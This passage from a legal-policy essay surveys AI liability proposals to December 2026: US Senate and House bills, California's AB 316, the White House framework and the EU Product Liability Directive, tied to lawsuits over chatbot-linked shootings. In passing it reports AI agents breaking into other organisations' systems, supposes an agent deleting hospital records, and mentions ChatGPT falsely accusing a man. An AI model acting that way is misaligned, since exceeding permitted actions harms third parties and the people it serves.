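The suits over the two shootings could test this. The Canadian families' best evidence is that OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar and banned her. In Florida, OpenAI's best argument is that it did not know what Ikner was planning. If OpenAI lost the Canadian cases because it had monitored its users and won in Florida because it had not, other companies would have a reason to monitor less. Judges can avoid that result without finding OpenAI liable in both. In Florida, they would have to ask what a reasonable company would have noticed. In the Canadian cases, they would have to judge OpenAI's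 decision not to call the police by what its staff knew at the time, and give the company some credit for banning the account.

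## 2023 to 2026: statutes that could override the courts

A legislature could settle many of the questions in the shooting suits before any appeals court does. For example, it could declare that a chatbot is a product, or that a company never has to pay for a user's crime. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed both kinds of rule for AI, but Congress had enacted neither. California and the European Union had changed their own rules.

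### Removing a defence

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop companies from using Section 230 as a defense against claims involving generative AI. Nolan (2025) reports in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

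Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Nolan that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and that Hawley wanted to act before they extended it to AI. Walke also thinks that Section 230 as written excludes chatbots. If he is right, the bill would mainly have saved plaintiffs some years of argument. But it could also have been too broad. A social network that used generative AI to accurately translate a user's libel might have lost its protection for an accusation that someone else wrote.

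California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes a different defence. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer answer a claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other people. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records while tidying a database. Its maker can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion. Because much the same evidence would support both arguments, the law may change how lawyers phrase the defence more than how often it succeeds.

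### Creating a new claim

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court. They could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last would not require proof of carelessness.

The bill would settle several disputes in the chatbot cases. It would treat every AI system as a product, so OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. It would count the choice of training data as part of the design. It would also cover foreseeable misuse and presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. Companies could not use their terms of service to unreasonably limit their liability.

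The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which product liability mostly leaves out. Under it, Mark Walters could perhaps have sued over ChatGPT's false accusation as a product defect and avoided some of the rules of libel, though a court would have had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed that. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a company could still raise it as a defence.

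Durbin said that "opening the courtroom" to victims would force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg is concerned that the AI LEAD Act would be unfair because it would cover suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier (*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). That concern is stronger for liability without fault than for negligence, since companies already had to expect negligence claims. The bill has not moved beyond introduction, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*.

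More proposals followed in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). If a recklessly made product crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, Hawley said at a hearing, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

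A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, whereas liability under the Hawley-Murphy bill would depend on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

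Law professors disagree about how much of this the courts could do without new statutes. Paul Ohm told the hearing that the common law can adapt to new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent. The gap Weil describes is widest when the developer was careful, because a negligence claim then fails too. Trahan's draft would fill that gap, but the Hawley-Murphy bill apparently would not.

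### Protection on conditions

Republican U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which would make a developer immune from civil claims over its system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a description of its training data, tests and limitations, and tell professionals how it is known to fail. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness.

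Lummis said that her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)). The bill would not help OpenAI against the families in San Francisco, because their relatives were not clients of a professional who was using ChatGPT.

There is a good case for this kind of bargain. Plaintiffs usually can't learn how a company tested its system until their claim survives a motion to dismiss, and a duty to publish would give them some of that information earlier. The company would also have less reason to fear what its own tests might reveal.

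The first objection is to the bill's definition of an adequate disclosure, which must be prepared "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". If every company publishes little, they can all still be immune. One unusually open company could raise the standard for the rest, but companies that benefit from a low standard have little reason to let that happen.

The conditions also concern what a developer discloses more than how safe its system is. Suppose a system that reads scans misses one tumour in ten, its maker discloses this, and an inexpensive change would have halved the misses. A doctor uses the system with reasonable care and a patient dies. The family could not sue the maker unless the maker had been reckless, and would probably lose against the doctor. Conditions can outlast the technology Congress had in mind. The DMCA still does not require hosts to look for infringing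 copies, although YouTube showed years ago that a large host could find them automatically.

Lawmakers could try to keep the standard up to date by letting private bodies set it. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence to some injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their model. Such bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature could, but they might also compete for customers by being lenient. The bill did not pass that year.

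The AI LEAD Act offers a better compromise. A product that breaks a safety rule would count as defective, while a court could count compliance in a company's favour but would not have to clear the company. Companies would get less certainty than under Lummis's bill, but a weak rule could not protect an obviously dangerous product. Lummis's proposal seems to have attracted little support. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction.

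### Limiting what states can do

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published five days before *Cox*, asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It says states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children. These recommendations have no legal force of their own.

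"Penalize" could refer only to fines and to special duties for AI companies. Lawfare gives the example of a Colorado law that created a duty of care for developers of systems that make consequential decisions. But if the word also covers damages, a statute that used it could end Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting. A judge would have good grounds for the narrower reading, because the framework also says that states should keep enforcing "laws of general applicability", which include ordinary negligence law. A carefully written statute would specify whether damages are covered, so that a judge would not have to decide.

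Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, reads the clause as a way Congress could protect AI companies from liability without deciding whether Section 230 covers chatbots. The law firm Proskauer makes a similar comparison in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

Tran's main concern is that nobody can say exactly where a chatbot's design ends and its user's conduct begins. She expects that narrow duties would survive, such as the requirement in California's SB 243 that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis. A broader duty to keep adapting safeguards as users change their behaviour would be easier to attack as a penalty for what users do. State legislatures might then write only the narrow kind. (SB 243 also lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation if that is more than the actual damages, a small version of copyright's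 statutory damages.)

Other drafts combine limits on the states with new duties or exceptions:

- A June 2026 draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would override state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would keep common-law remedies, according to Hujber, so negligence suits could continue. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).
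- The Trump America AI Act, a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would make developers take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states protect people more strongly (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). It would also phase out Section 230 altogether, according to PYMNTS.
- In September 2026 Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for the most advanced models. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had not published a text.

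By then the administration was speaking more favorably about lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. That position is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the March framework, because lawsuits can keep companies careful only if state courts are free to hear them.

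### Are legislators copying Section 230 or the DMCA?

Most supporters of the liability bills treat Section 230 as a mistake to avoid. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said in support of the AI LEAD Act, "We must not repeat the same mistakes with AI" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). Like the DMCA, Lummis's bill would make protection conditional, but developers would have to publish documents in advance, while hosts under the DMCA have to remove specific material after a complaint.

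Congress copied the DMCA's notice-and-takedown approach in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The Act lacks the DMCA's counter-notice procedure, so a person whose lawful picture is removed has less chance of getting it restored.

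This is the clearest example of a copyright mechanism moving into the law on personal harm, but it suits chatbots poorly. A platform can take down a picture that is still online, but a suicidal user may act on a chatbot's answer before anyone can complain. Notice would work better for false accusations. If a chatbot keeps saying that a dentist has lost her licence, she could ask the company to block the claim.

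The closest model for the White House's clause on third parties is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which required Mexico to prove aiding and abetting, rather than Section 230 or the DMCA. Both the Act and the clause concern crimes that other people commit with a company's product. But the Act has exceptions, including one for negligent entrustment, and the framework proposes none specifically for its clause. On a broad reading of the clause, Joshi could not sue OpenAI for negligent entrustment, although she could sue a shop that had sold a gun to an obviously dangerous customer.

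| Measure | Suit by a user's family, as in *Raine* | Suit by a user's victim, such as Joshi's | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's 2023 bill | Would remove a possible defence | Would remove a possible defence | Expired |
| California's AB 316 | Little effect | Little effect, and only under California law | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Would make ChatGPT a product | Would also cover foreseeable misuse | Introduced |
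| RISE Act | No effect | No effect | Introduced |
| White House clause | Probably no effect, as no third party broke the law | Could end the suit on a broad reading | Recommendation only |

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. As in American product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

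The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. Joshi would still have trouble proving causation under this rule, because it depends partly on what the gunman would have done anyway. While a company controls the software, it also remains responsible for defects that arise from its updates or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

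But the directive does not fully answer the question raised by the mushroom book. Its introductory text says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended putting grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company will compare its answers to that column, and an injured user will reply that the software's purpose is to produce answers.

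The directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

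### *Cox* and the new Congress

In April 2026, lawyers expected the content industries to lobby for a broader rule on contributory liability than the one in *Cox*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026). Law professor Justin Hughes thought the ruling might also help Representatives Darrell Issa and Zoe Lofgren get pirate websites blocked. Blocking those sites would not affect the pictures Midjourney makes. It is unclear whether anyone has introduced a bill to reverse *Cox*.

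Under the White House framework, Congress would leave fair use to the courts and keep monitoring copyright rulings. If Congress reversed *Cox* and enacted a broad version of the clause on third parties, an AI company might have to pay a film studio for infringement by a user it knew about, but owe nothing to the family of someone a user had killed. Section 230 and the DMCA created the same difference for websites in the 1990s.

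Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing and consumer safeguards, and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The report did not identify a specific bill.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will expire. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will also need new lead sponsors, because Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and with it much of his power to decide which AI bills the committee considers. Liability bills are therefore more likely to get a hearing and a committee vote than they were in 2025. To become law, they would still generally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of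 a president whose advisers say existing law is enough. A broad override of state law now looks unlikely unless Republicans can trade it for a federal duty of care, a deal that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing in September.
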